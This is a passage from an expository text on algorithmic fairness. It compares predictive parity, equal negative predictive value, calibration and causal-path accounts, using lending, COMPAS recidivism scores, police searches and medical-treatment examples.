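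Heidari and colleagues say that both assumptions need checking in each setting, and give an example where they hold. Students on an online course decide when to take a hard oral exam, and those who fail must wait a year to try again. A model predicts from their study habits whether they will pass. Students benefit from passing, while a favourable prediction has no value in itself. They are also plausibly responsible for how they have studied. It would be unfair if a "pass" prediction were less reliable for one racial group, because its members would lose a year more often by trusting it. Heidari and colleagues also mention drunk driving as an example of the first assumption alone, since the law punishes drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they crash.

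The luck-egalitarian argument fits loans badly, because it gives a refused applicant who would have repaid an advantage of 1, which implies they got more than they deserved. That makes sense for a student who passes against expectations, but not for someone who never received the money. The argument fits COMPAS no better. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about crime among a defendant's friends and family, which the defendant is hardly responsible for, and the defendant receives detention or release from the system, not a later arrest. So the argument supports equal predictive values mainly for advice, where people act on a prediction for their own benefit.

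### Who has a claim, and to what

Baumann and colleagues address a similar question with a framework that separates predictive parity from equal NPV. It has four parts: the value of each result to the people affected, the groups to compare, the feature that gives people equal moral claims (the "claim differentiator"), and the pattern a just distribution should follow.

Suppose that everyone who is selected has an equal claim, and that justice means equality. Let a selection be worth w1 to a person whose outcome is 1, and w0 to a person whose outcome is 0. The average value among a group's selected members is

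w1 × PPV + w0 × (1 − PPV) = w0 + (w1 − w0) × PPV

Predictive parity is the right comparison when w1 and w0 are the same for every group and differ from each other, because this average is then equal across groups exactly when PPV is equal.

Each part of the condition can fail:

- **The values may depend on the group.** Say that a repaid loan is worth 10 to a borrower and a default costs 20. With a PPV of 80%, borrowers gain 4 on average. If a default costs 40 in a group with fewer savings, borrowers there gain nothing on average at the same PPV, and they would need a PPV of 88% to gain 4.
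- **The outcome may make no difference.** If a month in jail is equally bad for a defendant who would have reoffended and one who wouldn't, then w1 equals w0, and the harm to the people detained doesn't depend on PPV at all. Predictive parity matters only if detaining the second defendant is a greater wrong.
- **Equality may be the wrong pattern.** Baumann and colleagues describe a cancer drug that works but has bad side effects for some patients. On their scale, a treated patient scores 0 without side effects and −0.8 with them, and an untreated patient scores −0.4. Treatment is worthwhile for anyone with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects.

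They argue that equal selection rates for the drug could hurt a minority whose members are more prone to side effects, because the hospital would have to treat people for whom the drug does more harm than good. Equal PPV would cause a different problem. Suppose that 90% of treated majority patients and 70% of treated minority patients avoid side effects. To close the gap, the hospital could stop treating minority patients with a 60% chance of avoiding them, who score −0.32 on average with the drug and −0.4 without it. This would make those patients worse off for the sake of equality, which philosophers call levelling down. Baumann and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

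The claim differentiator explains why reasonable people want different fairness criteria, depending on what they know about themselves. Applicants who are sure they would repay want to know how often people like them get a loan. This is the true positive rate, which in the loan example is 80% in group A and 40% in group B. People who already have a loan care more about how likely it is to end in default, which is 20% in both groups. Refused applicants who don't know whether they would have repaid can ask how often such refusals are mistakes. This is the false omission rate, which is 30% in both groups.

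These questions are distinct. A creditworthy applicant in group B can accept that the bank's approvals are equally reliable for both groups and still object to facing three times the risk of refusal. That objection defeats predictive parity as a claim about the whole lending policy, though it has no force against it as a claim about borrowers.

Whether a criterion should consider only the people selected also depends on whether selection is a burden or a benefit. Drivers the police don't search lose nothing, so it is reasonable to focus on those they do search. When selection brings a scarce benefit, the people passed over bear most of the loss, but a criterion that gives claims only to those selected leaves them out.

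Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reach a similar conclusion about sufficiency, the broader condition that a prediction mean the same thing in every group. They treat fairness as the absence of wrongful discrimination and argue that violating calibration between groups is unfair in some uses of a prediction but not in others. A single example, such as Hedden's coins, therefore can't show whether fairness requires calibration in other cases.

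### The rule of thumb and actual practice

Makhlouf and colleagues offer practitioners a rule of thumb that is simpler than a theory of moral claims. They suggest equal PPV where a mistaken selection is the more serious error, and equal true positive rates where a missed candidate is, as in loans and hiring. The table compares this rule with what people in the earlier cases did.

| Setting | Costly error | Criterion under the rule | What people compared |
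|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism scores | Labelling a non-reoffender higher risk | Equal PPV | PPV (Northpointe); error rates (ProPublica) |
| Police searches | Searching an innocent driver | Equal PPV | Hit rates, often with search rates |
| Mortgages | Refusing a creditworthy applicant | Equal true positive rate | Default rates and approval rates |
| Hiring in New York City | Rejecting a good candidate | Equal true positive rate | Selection rates |
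| Hospital care programme | Missing a very sick patient | Equal true positive rate | Illness at the same score |

In practice, people follow the rule only for burdens, and even then not completely. ProPublica and Northpointe both worried about people wrongly labelled higher risk, but they disagreed about which rate should be equal. Knowing that false positives are the more harmful error doesn't settle which rate to equalize.

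Nobody in these cases used the criterion that the rule recommends for benefits. The main reason is probably that lenders and employers don't learn how the people they turned away would have done. The hospital did have this information, but its main problem was the choice of outcome, which the rule takes as given. In mortgage lending, wrongful approvals can also do harm, as wrongful denials do, because a borrower who defaults can lose a home.

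The rule recommends equal PPV where mistaken selections do a lot of harm, but requiring it changes least in those settings. Decision-makers who take that harm seriously set a high threshold, which brings PPVs together without any fairness rule. If a court detains only people with a risk above 85%, PPV must lie between 85% and 100% in every group. Requiring equal PPV would change most where missed cases matter more, because thresholds there are low. In the earlier experiment on the Broward data, the PPVs matched at the 85% threshold but were eight points apart at 15%, a threshold that suits a court that mainly fears wrongful release.

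### Which routes from group to outcome are legitimate

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, ask what causes the connection between a person's group and an outcome, rather than which error is worse. In their model of the Broward data, race may be linked to reoffending directly, indirectly through juvenile offences, prior offences and the charge, or through its association with age and sex, which race doesn't cause.

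Someone has to decide whether each route is a legitimate basis for prediction. Plečko and Bareinboim borrow the idea of business necessity from employment law. A legitimate route should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome, and any other route should not affect the prediction at all. This gives equal selection rates when no route is legitimate and predictive parity, by which they mean sufficiency, when every route is. Other choices fall between the two, so the criteria are ends of one scale rather than rival definitions.

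On this account, predictive parity is the right requirement when people accept every way in which group membership is connected to the outcome. This is a strong condition, and someone who defends a risk score by its equal predictive values is assuming that it holds.

The account is inexact, because matching the size of each effect doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Suppose the bank drew lots, lending to a random 60% of group A and a random 40% of group B. The gap in loans would equal the gap in repayment, so any legitimate route would have the right effect, but PPV would be 60% in A and 40% in B. The link does hold for a score that is as accurate as the data allow, and Plečko and Bareinboim prove that such a score satisfies sufficiency. They also treat scores and yes/no labels as nearly interchangeable here, although a calibrated score can fail predictive parity when a cut-off turns it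 into yes/no labels.

They applied the method to COMPAS, comparing white and non-white defendants. The table shows how many percentage points each route adds to the gap between the two groups.

| Route | Gap in actual reoffending | Gap in Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Through offence record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 |

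They imagine a court that accepts only age and sex as legitimate. The predictions then fail on the other two routes, where the effects should both be zero. They would fail even if the court accepted every route, because race has a clear direct effect on the predictions but none on reoffending in this data.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the predictions violate the legal ban on disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of race). That seems too strong. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, and "direct" in this model means only that the effect doesn't pass through the recorded variables. The defendants' answers about jobs, housing and friends are missing from the data, so their influence would show up as a direct effect.

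The researchers also built new predictors for four choices of which routes to treat as legitimate. The predictor that allowed no routes had the smallest gap in selection rates and the largest gap in outcomes among people with the same prediction. The predictor that allowed routes through offence record and through age and sex had the largest gap in selection rates and the smallest gap in outcomes, and was among the more accurate.

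They call their imaginary court's choice arbitrary, and a real court would also find that choice hard to make. Letting prior offences fully affect a score is defensible if longer records result from more crime, but not if they result from more police patrols, and arrest data can't separate the two.
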